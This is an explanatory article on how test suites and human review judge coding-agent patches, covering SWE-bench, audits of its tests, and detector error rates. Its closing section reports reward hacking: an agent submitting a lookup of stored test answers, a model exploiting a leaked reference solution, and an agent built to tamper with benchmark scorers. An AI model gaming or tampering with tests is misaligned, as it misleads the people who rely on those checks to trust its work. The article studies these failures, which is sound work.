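# Unit tests and human review as failure detectors for coding agents

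## How a coding agent works and how a test suite judges it

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading and editing the files of a software project and running commands to complete a programming task. At the end it submits a patch, the set of code changes it proposes. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs and add features, and AI companies use them to measure how well their models can program.

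Test suites and human review are two common ways to find out whether a coding agent's patch is wrong. A test suite is a collection of unit tests, which are short programs that each call one piece of the code with a known input and compare the result with what the test's writer expected. In human review, a programmer reads the patch and either accepts it or objects. Both are failure detectors, meaning procedures that check an agent's work and either flag a problem or pass it. How far anyone can trust a patch that passes depends on how often these detectors are wrong and whether the things they require are available.

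### The loop

SWE-agent (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) is a useful example of a coding agent because it is documented in detail and the basic loop has changed little since. It consists of a language model, GPT-4 Turbo in the paper's main runs, and a program that passes text to and from the model. The text starts with a description of the available commands, the bug report to resolve and, usually, a demonstration from another task. The program then repeats one cycle. It sends the model the text so far, and the model replies with a thought, which is a short piece of reasoning in plain English, and a single command. The program runs the command inside a container, a sealed-off Linux environment holding a copy of the project, and adds the reply and the command's output to the text. The full record of thoughts, commands and outputs is called the run's trajectory.

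The model can use ordinary Linux commands, but SWE-agent also gives it a few special commands to search for a file name or phrase, open a file in a window of 100 lines, replace a range of lines, and submit. If a search finds more than 50 matches, SWE-agent shows none of them and suggests a narrower query. It also shrinks all but the last five outputs to one line each, so that old file contents don't crowd out the current ones. On a subset of 300 tasks, the same model solved 11% with a plain command line and 18% with SWE-agent's commands.

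One of the conveniences, a linter, is a small failure detector. It looks for malformed code without running it, and it checks the changed file after each edit. If the edit has introduced a syntax error or an undefined name, SWE-agent discards the edit and shows the model the error message. At least one edit failed in 51.7% of the runs, and removing the linter lowered the score on the 300-task subset from 18% to 15%. But the linter checks only whether code is well formed, which is a much weaker property than being correct. It also rejects some reasonable edits. For example, an agent gets an error if it deletes an argument from the first line of a function while other lines still use it, even if it plans to clean up those lines in its next step.

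Successful runs tend to follow the same course:

1. Reproduce the bug, by writing a short script that triggers it.
2. Find the responsible code, first with a broad search of the project and then inside particular files.
3. Edit the code.
4. Run the script again, and go back to editing (or searching) if the bug is still there.
5. Submit.

Some runs skip the reproduction and begin with the search. From about the fifth step onwards the two most frequent commands are the one that edits and the one that runs Python. Yang and colleagues also found that SWE-agent succeeds quickly and fails slowly: its successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while the unsuccessful ones averaged 21. (A median against a mean is a rough comparison, but the gap is wide.)

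A run ends when the model issues the submit command or when the run exceeds its $4 budget, in which case SWE-agent submits whatever edits exist at that point. Nothing in the loop establishes that the bug is gone. The reproduction script comes closest, but the same model wrote both the script and the patch from the same reading of the bug report. If the model misread the report, the script can pass even though the patch is wrong. Roughly half of the failed runs that Yang and colleagues classified ended in an implementation that was incorrect or too narrow, which a linter would not have detected.

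### The verdict

So something outside the loop has to judge the patch. For SWE-agent, that was SWE-bench, a benchmark from largely the same Princeton group. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from the history of twelve popular open-source Python projects.

These projects keep their code on GitHub, where a user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens a written report called an issue. Somebody then submits a proposed change, called a pull request, to resolve it, and if the project's maintainers approve, they merge the change into the code. Careful contributors include tests in the same pull request so that the bug can't return unnoticed. Jimenez and colleagues looked for merged pull requests that resolve an issue and change the project's test files.

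They then split the changes in each pull request into two patches. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the test patch. All other changes became the reference patch, the human-written change that originally solved the task (many papers call it the gold patch). The task description consists of the issue's text and any comments made before the pull request's first commit, since later comments might have given the solution away. The agent gets this description and the repository as it stood just before the fix.

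Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests with and without the reference patch to find which ones relate to the issue. A test that fails without the patch and passes with it is called a fail-to-pass test, and it serves as the evidence that the issue is fixed. Tests that pass either way are called pass-to-pass tests, and they check that a patch hasn't broken something that used to work. They dropped every task that had no fail-to-pass test or that would not install and run. They also dropped tasks where the tests seemed to call a function that only the reference patch creates, since an agent could not be expected to guess the function's name. The full selection process reduced about 93,000 pull requests to 2,294 tasks.

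When an agent has submitted its patch, the verdict goes as follows.

1. A script resets the repository to its state before the fix and installs the project.
2. It applies the test patch. These are hidden tests: the agent never saw them while it worked.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch doesn't fit, the script tries to repair its formatting and applies it again; if that fails too, the score is zero.
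4. It runs the test files that the test patch touches.
5. It compares the log with the two lists of tests. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A test that is missing from the log counts as a failure.

The script gives no partial credit. It checks only how the agent's code behaves when the tests call it and never compares that code with the reference patch.

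That makes the number of tests important. The average task has about 121 of them, which sounds thorough, but only 9 of those are fail-to-pass tests, and a few tasks with enormous lists pull even that figure up. Only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. In the remaining 60%, then, a single test carries the entire question of whether the agent fixed what the issue asked it to fix. (One test can contain many separate checks, so this is less thin than it sounds, though still fairly thin.)

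### A task from start to finish

The task django__django-11099 is about as small as these tasks get. Django is a framework for building websites, and it checks every new username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The pattern requires the start of the text, then one or more letters, digits, underscores or the characters `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`, then the end of the text. Grosse pointed out in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that in Python, the `$` that marks the end also allows a line break in the last position, so "joe" followed by a line break counted as a valid username. Grosse suggested the pattern `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead, because `\Z` matches only at the very end of the text.

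The reference patch appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The patch replaces `$` with `\Z` in two lines, one in the validator for ASCII names and one in the validator for names in any script. It keeps the `^` at the front because the contributor had confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave identically in this setting.

The tests are in Django's *test_validators.py*, which in version 4.2 has one test for each validator. The ASCII test uses three names that the validator must accept (glenn, GLEnN and jean-marc) and five that it must reject, including "trailingnewline" with a line break at the end. With the old pattern, the validator accepts the name with the line break instead of raising the required error, so the test fails. With the new pattern, the test passes. The other validator's test changes in the same way, so both behave as fail-to-pass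 tests. Other tests in the file, such as those for minimum password length, don't use the pattern. They pass before and after the change, so they behave as pass-to-pass tests.

Now consider three patches that an agent might submit.

- Grosse's own suggestion, with `\A` in place of `^`. It differs from the reference patch in its text but not in its behaviour, and it passes.
- A patch that repairs the ASCII validator and forgets the other one. One test fails, and the task counts as unresolved.
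- A patch that puts in `\Z` correctly but drops `.`, `@` and `+` from the permitted characters by accident. It passes every test in the file, since none of the names on the two "accept" lists contains any of these characters.

The third patch is made up, but it would block new sign-ups on any site where people use an email address as their username. A human reviewer would have a decent chance of spotting the problem in a two-line change. Another test in Django's large suite might also fail, but SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed.

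When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only this task's identifier, the model wrote out the reference patch from memory, down to the line numbers. That patch would pass the tests, as it should, because the code is correct. But passing doesn't show whether the model worked out the fix or remembered it.

### Where the scores stand

SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks in 2024, or 12.47%. This was a large improvement over the original SWE-bench experiments, where Claude 2 resolved 1.96% when it was given a selection of files and had to write its patch in a single response.

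That figure is now out of date. Most reports since have used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 after software developers had screened the originals for clear descriptions and fair tests. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, and six other models scored 95% or above. All seven ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop whose only tool is a command line, so stronger models don't need the elaborate interface that helped GPT-4 Turbo so much.

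The 12.47% and 97.0% scores are not directly comparable, since the 500 tasks are a cleaner selection from the 2,294. Most of the 500 are also small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the annotators expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for around 90% of them. Even so, the progress is enormous, and it has left the benchmark with little room to measure further progress. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026, citing training data that contained the solutions and tests that reject correct patches. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. On SWE-bench Pro, the intended replacement, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then withdrew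 its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro because it judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken.

### Who knows the right answer?

The whole procedure works only if somebody knew in advance what the code should do. Software testers call this difficulty the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys research on the problem, which is how to tell, for a given input, a program's desired behaviour from behaviour that may be incorrect. A test oracle is whatever makes that distinction.

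In the Django task, the oracle is a pair of short lists. A computer could generate a million usernames and run the validator on all of them in seconds, but somebody would still have to say whether the validator should have accepted each one. Barr and colleagues discuss partial solutions, such as formal specifications, models of the program, and metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between several outputs instead of any single output. For example, if the validator accepts a username, it must reject the same username with a line break added. This one rule can check a million names, but it tests only the property that somebody thought to write down. Where no automated oracle exists, a human has to decide whether the behaviour is correct.

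SWE-bench uses tests from a project's history as its oracle. A contributor who understood the issue wrote the tests, and the maintainers agreed that the change was right. The tests are still an imperfect oracle because the contributor was checking one specific change, which, as OpenAI notes, is different from defining a standard that any correct solution would meet.

When an issue has just been opened, no contributor has written a reference patch for it yet. The project's existing tests can show that an agent has broken something. But if they were all passing when the bug turned up, none of them detects the bug, so they can't show whether the agent has fixed it. Somebody who runs an agent on a new issue can therefore check only the pass-to-pass half of the SWE-bench verdict, and has no fail-to-pass tests to show that the issue is resolved.

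### What a pass is worth

A failure detector can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure that the detector does not flag; the Django patch that locks out email addresses would be one. A false alarm occurs when the detector flags sound work. Epoch AI gives an example when explaining why it tells models not to change the tests: a model might sensibly reorganise the code and rename a method, and the hidden tests would fail because they still call the old name. Benchmark papers often call a miss a "false positive" and a false alarm a "false negative", because they count a passing patch as a positive. People who build alarms use these terms the other way round, which is a good reason to avoid both.

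Neither error rate on its own says how far to trust a patch that has passed. For that one also needs to know how good the patches were to begin with. Let $s$ be the share of an agent's patches that are sound, $m$ the miss rate (the share of faulty patches that the detector accepts) and $f$ the false-alarm rate (the share of sound patches that it rejects). Sound patches that get through make up $s(1-f)$ of the total, and faulty patches that get through make up $(1-s)m$. Among the accepted patches, the sound share is therefore

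$$\frac{s(1-f)}{s(1-f)+(1-s)m}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector accepts 20% of faulty patches ($m = 0.2$) and rejects 10% of sound ones ($f = 0.1$). If an agent gets 60 of 100 patches right, the detector accepts 54 of the sound patches and 8 of the 40 faulty ones, so 54 of the 62 accepted patches, or 87%, are sound. If the agent gets only 20 of 100 right, the same detector accepts 18 sound patches and 16 faulty ones, and the sound share drops to 53%. The detector's approval is therefore weaker evidence that a patch is sound when the agent is less reliable, even though the detector's error rates haven't changed.

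Acceptance multiplies the odds that a patch is sound by $(1-f)/m$, which is 4.5 in this example for any agent. For the weaker agent, halving the false-alarm rate raises the share of accepted patches that are sound from 53% to 54%, while halving the miss rate raises it to 69%. False alarms lead people to throw away good work or spend time finding out why it failed, but they have little effect on how trustworthy the accepted patches are.

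A benchmark score is the share of patches that the detector accepts, sound or not. The weaker agent scores 34% but solves only 20%, so its score is 14 points too high. The stronger agent scores 62% and solves 60%. Its score is nearly right because the unsound patches that the detector accepts almost offset the sound ones it rejects.

The formula needs values for $m$ and $f$, and measuring them requires gold labels, which are verdicts of right or wrong that everyone agrees to treat as the truth. Those labels come from further tests or reviewers with error rates of their own. The value of $m$ also depends on the kind of faulty patch being tested. Nearly any test catches a patch that crashes on every input, but a patch that fails only in one unusual case may pass them all. As agents improve, more of their remaining failures will probably be of the second kind. In that case $m$ could rise along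 with $s$, and a calculation that holds $m$ constant would be too optimistic about strong agents.

### What the two detectors take for granted

Tests and human review both work only under certain conditions, and the formula has nothing to say about a case where one of the detectors is simply absent. There are five assumptions to check:

- A reference answer exists. Someone has already solved the task, or can at least state what a correct solution would do.
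- The tests capture what was asked. They check the behaviour that the issue describes, all of it, and nothing that the issue leaves open.
- The agent is not fitting itself to the tests. It tries to solve the task, and passes because it succeeded.
- A competent person looks. Somebody who understands the code reads the patch with enough care to notice what is wrong with it.
- The verdict comes in time. SWE-bench can wait until the agent has finished, since a bad patch in a container harms nobody; an agent at work on a live system may have done the damage by then.

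## When the tests themselves are wrong

The assumption that the tests capture what was asked is the easiest of the five to check, because the benchmarks' tests and many of the agents' patches are public. Researchers have checked it several times since 2024 and have found some tests so loose that faulty patches pass them, and others so strict that they fail a patch that does everything the issue asked for.

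### A test written for one patch

A contributor's test only has to check their own patch, so a few inputs are enough, and the contributor tends to pick the ones they had in mind while writing the code. SWE-bench then uses the same test to judge patches from dozens of agents, which make mistakes the contributor had no reason to think about.

PolyFit, a function in the Python statistical charting library Seaborn, fits a polynomial curve to a set of points. One SWE-bench task is to make it handle missing values in the inputs x and y. The test that came with the human fix covers only the case where both x and y have missing values. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show a patch from an IBM agent that passes this test but is wrong.

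The patch deletes the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the remaining lengths differ. It passes the original test, so the two columns in that test must lose the same number of values. But when only x has missing values, the lengths differ and the function raises an error on the kind of data it was meant to handle. Yu and colleagues added a test for this case, and the patch fails it.

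A gap in each column could be worse than a gap in one. Suppose x is 1, 2, missing, 4, 5 and y is 2, 4, 6, missing, 10. The three complete points lie on a line with slope 2. The patch removes one value from each column, so the lengths still match and it raises no error. If the code then pairs the remaining values by position, it matches the 4 in x with the 6 in y, a point that was never in the data, and the fitted slope is 1.8.

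A sound fix drops the entire data point whenever either value is missing. A contributor whose code does that has little reason to test each missing value separately, because the code treats both cases the same way.

### The same problem in older repair tools

This weakness was familiar in automated program repair before language models could program. Repair tools take a buggy program and a test suite and look for an edit that makes every test pass. GenProg deletes lines or copies them from elsewhere in the program, keeps the variants that pass more tests, and recombines those variants. TrpAutoRepair tries single edits at random. For years, researchers often judged a patch with the same tests the tool had used to build it, so they could not tell whether the patch had broken something the tests didn't cover.

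In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues gave repair tools one test suite and scored the resulting patches with another. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs (one finds the median of three numbers) that students had submitted in an introductory course. Each program has two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the text of the assignment. A tool called KLEE generated most of the other by working out inputs that reach every branch of the instructor's solution.

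GenProg found a patch that passed all the tests it was given in 25.9% of its runs, and TrpAutoRepair did so in 31.1%. On a suite that the tools were not given, the median patch from either one passed 75.0% of the tests. Smith and colleagues called this overfitting, a term from machine learning. Overfitting was worse when the tools had fewer tests to work with. For programs that already passed most of their tests, both tools were more likely to break something in the withheld suite than to fix something. Patches built with the instructor's tests did much better on KLEE's tests than patches built with KLEE's tests did on the instructor's. Students who fixed their own programs overfitted about as much as the tools did.

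Unlike GenProg, a coding agent on SWE-bench can't search for a patch that satisfies the tests, because the tests are hidden from it. (The next section covers agents that do find ways to work towards the tests.) Its patches can still pass without being correct, since any test suite checks only some of the behaviour that the program should have. The gap between passing and being correct can be measured the same way as for GenProg, by writing a second set of tests and running the accepted patches through it.

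### Writing a second set of tests

UTBoost does this with a language model. Given a task, GPT-4o picks the three files where a new test would most likely belong, then the functions or classes inside them, then the lines. It writes tests for that spot 61 times, with different amounts of randomness so that the attempts vary.

A new test also needs an oracle, and UTBoost takes the reference patch as its oracle. If $P$ is the program with the reference patch, $P'$ the program with the agent's patch and $T$ the new tests, then the results should agree:

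$$P(T) = P'(T)$$

When two patches get different results on a new test, one of them has failed it, but that alone doesn't show which patch is at fault or whether the test was reasonable. Two of UTBoost's developers therefore read the tests and patches and decided each case. Generating the tests cost about $1.60 per task.

Yu and colleagues found 26 under-tested tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified and 23 among the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection from the original benchmark. The two sets overlap, so there are 36 different tasks in total. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for the 26 Verified tasks, and the new tests showed that 92 of them were wrong. For the Lite tasks, they showed that 170 of 599 were wrong.

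Yu and colleagues also found that the text-matching rules SWE-bench uses to read test results from the log misread many test names. In one Django task, a test's log entry runs over two lines, and the rule recorded a comment, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Such errors affected the lists of required tests in 271 of the 500 Verified tasks and 164 of the 300 Lite tasks. After repairing the rules, Yu and colleagues found that 79 patches on Verified and 64 on Lite had wrongly passed.

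Counting each patch once, the new tests and the repaired rules exposed 169 wrong patches on Verified and 176 on Lite. Nearly half of the misses on Verified came from the faulty rules, and better-written tests could not have prevented them.

The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on the Lite one, though the scores moved little. Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and a rival called devlo fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left them tied for first place. The original leaderboards gave a fair rough idea of how good the agents were but were misleading about which of two close competitors was better.

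That isn't reassuring, because UTBoost may not have found most of the misses. It can examine a task only if some agent's patch has already passed the task's tests, and it finds only the mistakes that GPT-4o's tests cover.

### Attacking the tests on purpose

A year later, the same first author went much further in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which starts by distinguishing two weaknesses in tests. Either no test runs the relevant line of code, or the tests run it but don't check for what is wrong with it.

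One example of a test that misses incorrect patches comes from a task about how Django opens a command-line session with a PostgreSQL database. The fix passes the password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion and passed this test, but they fail when the password is stored as a number.

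SWE-ABS works in two stages. In the first, GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests. It then loosens any that depend on incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run.

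In the second stage, GPT-5 tries to defeat the tests by writing mutants, which are versions of the reference patch that contain a subtle fault but still pass the original suite. A majority vote of three model judgements decides whether each mutant behaves differently from the reference patch. If a mutant behaves differently and passes the new tests, SWE-ABS adds a test to catch it. If it behaves the same and fails, some test must be too strict, so SWE-ABS loosens that test.

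Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The rejected patches came from 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Agents scored far lower to begin with on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, but their average drop was similar, at 16.5 points against 14.6 on Verified, which suggests that harder tasks don't come with better tests.

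The tests that GPT-5 wrote before either refinement already caught patches in 190 tasks. Tests for the unreached lines raised that to 198, and the mutants added another 53, for a total of 251. So a capable model could expose much of the weakness when simply asked to write more tests.

The 19.78% is the share of accepted patches that are wrong, not the miss rate $m$ from the previous section, but the same data can be used to estimate $m$. Thirty agents on 500 tasks made 15,000 attempts, and the original tests rejected 3,959 of them. If all of those rejections were right, 3,959 + 2,184 = 6,143 attempts were faulty, and the tests accepted 2,184 of them, a miss rate of 36%. If some of the rejections were false alarms, fewer attempts were faulty and the miss rate is higher. With $m$ at 0.36 or more, a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is sound by at most 2.8, compared with 4.5 in the earlier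 illustration.

### Could the added tests be wrong?

These results depend on the new tests being correct, and some were not. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which the added tests still checked some peculiarity of the reference patch. They rewrote those tests and obtained the figure of 2,184 afterward. They also reported results without the 53 tasks and ran UTBoost's older tests on the same patches for comparison.

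| Added tests | Tasks in which a passing patch fails | Passing patches rejected, of 11,041 | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS without the 53 tasks | 206 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.2 points |
| SWE-ABS with the 53 tasks repaired | 251 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 points |

The 53 tasks are 10.6% of the benchmark but account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, or 23%. Bad tests may not be the cause; agents may, for instance, get these tasks wrong more often because they are fiddly. But the first version of the tests for these tasks was demonstrably bad, so the lower figure of 15.2% seems safer to rely on. It implies a miss rate of about 30% instead of 36%.

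Yu and colleagues describe the 10.6% as a false-negative rate, which is a little misleading because it is the share of tasks with at least one bad test, not the rate at which the strengthened suite rejects sound patches. To measure that rate, independent programmers would have to read a random sample of the rejected patches without knowing the verdict. Yu and colleagues did read 100 rejected patches, but to sort them by cause. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and the rest to less common causes. Every category was a kind of error, so the sorting didn't really test whether the rejections were correct.

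UTBoost and SWE-ABS also both treat the reference patch as the standard of correctness, which creates a problem that more careful test-writing wouldn't remove. An issue usually leaves some behaviour open, and on those points the reference patch's behaviour becomes the rule. In the Django example, the issue as Yu and colleagues summarise it asks for the switch to an environment variable and doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. Failing on a numeric password is a real defect, so it seems fair to count those 25 patches as wrong. But in a less clear case, the same reasoning would reject a patch for making a different, equally sensible choice, so adding tests can create false alarms as well as reduce misses.

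### Tests that reject sound patches

False alarms were already common with SWE-bench's original tests. In one task, a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn accepts an argument called `copy` but ignores it. The user who opened the issue points this out and asks whether they are missing something. An agent might reasonably make the argument work. However, the hidden test requires the function to warn that the argument is obsolete, in exact wording that includes two version numbers. The contributors settled on that wording in a pull request discussion that the agent can't see.

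In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the human fix adds a helper function named `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, but the test file imports it. A patch that solves the problem without defining `get_annotation` therefore fails at the import, before any test runs. Jimenez and colleagues tried to remove such tasks when they built SWE-bench, but they missed this one. OpenAI calls such tests narrow because they enforce one particular implementation.

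Tests can also check behavior that the task description doesn't mention. OpenAI calls these tests "wide". One task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, comes from a pull request that fixed three issues in one function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fix the described issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

All of these tests served their purpose in the original project, but they become unfair when SWE-bench pairs them with a description that leaves out something the contributor knew. Either loosening the test or adding the missing requirement to the description would repair such a task.

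### Ninety-three developers

OpenAI tried a third option, which was to remove the bad tasks. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. A 2 or 3 on either scale from any one of them was enough to remove the task.

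Annotators flagged 38.3% of the SWE-bench tasks they reviewed for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks because of these and some other problems. That is probably more than were really unfair, since one strict annotator could overrule two others. OpenAI accepted this to have more confidence in the remaining tasks, 500 of which make up SWE-bench Verified.

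GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, partly because the new set has a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is consistent with the screening having removed tasks that no agent could pass.

The rating scales dealt with false alarms. If an annotator noticed that the tests were too weak, the place to say so was a free-text field for other major problems. That helps to explain why UTBoost and SWE-ABS could find so many misses in a set that three people per task had screened. (It is also just hard to notice a test that isn't there.)

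### The audits of 2026

The screening also missed many false alarms. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI picked the 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The reviewers judged that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws: 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests, and 5.1% had other problems.

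Three annotators per task had approved these tests two years earlier. One likely reason they missed the problems is that an unfair test is hard to recognise by reading it. A reviewer has to think of a correct solution that the test would reject, and reviewers know where to look when a strong model keeps failing a task. The two campaigns may also have applied different thresholds for calling a test unfair, since they used different reviewers and categories.

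The result is hard to reconcile with the most recent scores. The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, which OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model to pass. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so it failed only 15 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 flawed tasks, it passed the other 67. Either the auditors overestimated how hard these tests are to satisfy, or models have information that the task descriptions leave out.

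A flawed test can reject a sound solution that an agent worked out itself, yet accept one from an agent that remembers the project's history. There is direct evidence of the latter. The tests for one Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue never explicitly asks for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter might have been introduced around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and it added one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered nearly impossible.

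In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automated filter read the instructions, tests and agents' attempts for the benchmark's 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Investigator agents with access to the project's code then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

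Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate mixes the two errors. It includes misses, where the tests check too little and an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Subtracting those tasks leaves 24.7% and 23.3%, so in both reviews, roughly a quarter of the tasks have tests or instructions that can unfairly cause sound work to fail.

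They agree much less on misses, and both figures are probably too low. SWE-ABS found wrong patches in a share of its Pro tasks comparable to its 50% on Verified. The two measures differ in strictness, since SWE-ABS counts a task if even one accepted patch fails, while an auditor has to judge the tests as a whole inadequate. The auditors also never looked at the 445 tasks the filter had passed over.

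### One false alarm in 27

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported a much lower figure for false alarms. Its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is mainly about how the maintainers of three projects judged patches that had passed the tests. As a side check, the maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of the 27 issues (3.7%).

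METR's figure could be consistent with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, and flawed tests are bound to be more common among those. If the other 362 tasks were all fine, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the whole set. Nobody in that audit looked at the 362, so about 16% is a minimum. METR's figure rests on very few cases. With one in 27, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 19%, which includes 16%.

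The two figures also count different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests would reject a sound patch if an agent submitted one, but an agent can easily fail such a task with a patch that is wrong anyway. METR's maintainers were deciding whether they would merge a patch, which is a stricter standard than whether it works. They accepted only 68% of the original human patches when they reviewed them again without knowing the source. Both differences would lower METR's figure. However, METR's 27 issues came from failed attempts, so flawed tests should have been more common among them than in the benchmark as a whole, which would raise it. METR's sample is too small to count as evidence against OpenAI's result.

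The share of failures that are false alarms also rises as the agent gets better. In the earlier illustration, the tests reject 10% of sound patches and accept 20% of faulty ones. At those rates, an agent that gets 20 of 100 patches right has 2 sound patches and 64 faulty ones rejected, so 3% of its failures are false alarms. An agent that gets 60 right has 6 sound patches and 32 faulty ones rejected, so the share is 16%. An agent that gets 95 right has on average 9.5 sound patches and 4 faulty ones rejected, so about 70% of its recorded failures are errors in the tests.

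## When the agent works to pass the tests instead of doing the task

The agents in the last section did not deliberately make mistakes where the tests would miss them. Passing a limited set of tests is good evidence about the rest of a program only if the agent was working on the whole task. Ten exam questions can show whether a student knows a year's material, but not if the student prepared only for those ten.

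An agent that works to pass the tests raises the miss rate $m$. In the earlier illustration, $m$ was 0.2 and a pass multiplied the odds of soundness by 4.5. Suppose the agent builds a quarter of its faulty patches to pass the tests, and all of them do. The suite also accepts 20% of the other faulty patches, so $m$ becomes $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ and the multiplier drops to 2.25. If the agent built every faulty patch that way, $m$ would be 1 and a pass would be no evidence of soundness.

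### How training directs effort at the tests

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a script runs hidden tests on each result, and training makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely. Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?* that this scales well because no human has to judge the work. But the training depends only on whether the tests pass, so it reinforces a shortcut that passes them just as it would a real solution. Researchers call passing by such a shortcut reward hacking.

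Hiding the tests from the agent doesn't remove the problem, because training can reinforce any way of passing them, including ways that don't require reading them. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run in which the company's Laguna M.1 model gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models, but its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump. The model had learned to find the reference solution, which Poolside had accidentally left accessible.

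One comparison suggests that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to take shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training used mainly worked examples, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training used reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The models differ in all of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference. Thaman also gave each model only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks.

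### Accident, special-casing and interference

A patch can fit the tests by accident. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run a test suite that checked each feature separately, but Zhao and colleagues held back a second suite that tested the same features in combination.

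Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. One database program passed 100% of them but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and could group rows, but its grouping code couldn't handle columns from a join. An agent that adds one feature at a time, checking each against its own test, can easily produce a program like this without trying to deceive anyone.

The gap between the two pass rates was wider for larger programs. Among the worst cases (the 90th percentile), it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Some of the gap may reflect difficulty. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible suite, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on a C compiler task rose by 25 points. They call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems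 too broad a term for failures they describe as not deliberate.

An agent can also special-case the tests knowingly. On the compiler task, one agent submitted a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of them and none of the hidden tests. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program that chose between versions used the visible score, so it kept the lookup program. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like this were rare and that accidental fitting to the visible tests was much more common.

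An agent can also tamper with the tests or the program that scores them, and then the result no longer depends on whether the code works. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports on an agent that researchers built to attack scoring systems. It scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving any tasks. This shows how weak the scorers were, but not how often an ordinary agent would exploit them.

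Many of the 2026 measurements concern a fourth behaviour, looking up an existing fix. As with a fix remembered from training, the patch may be sound, but passing the tests is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a new issue.

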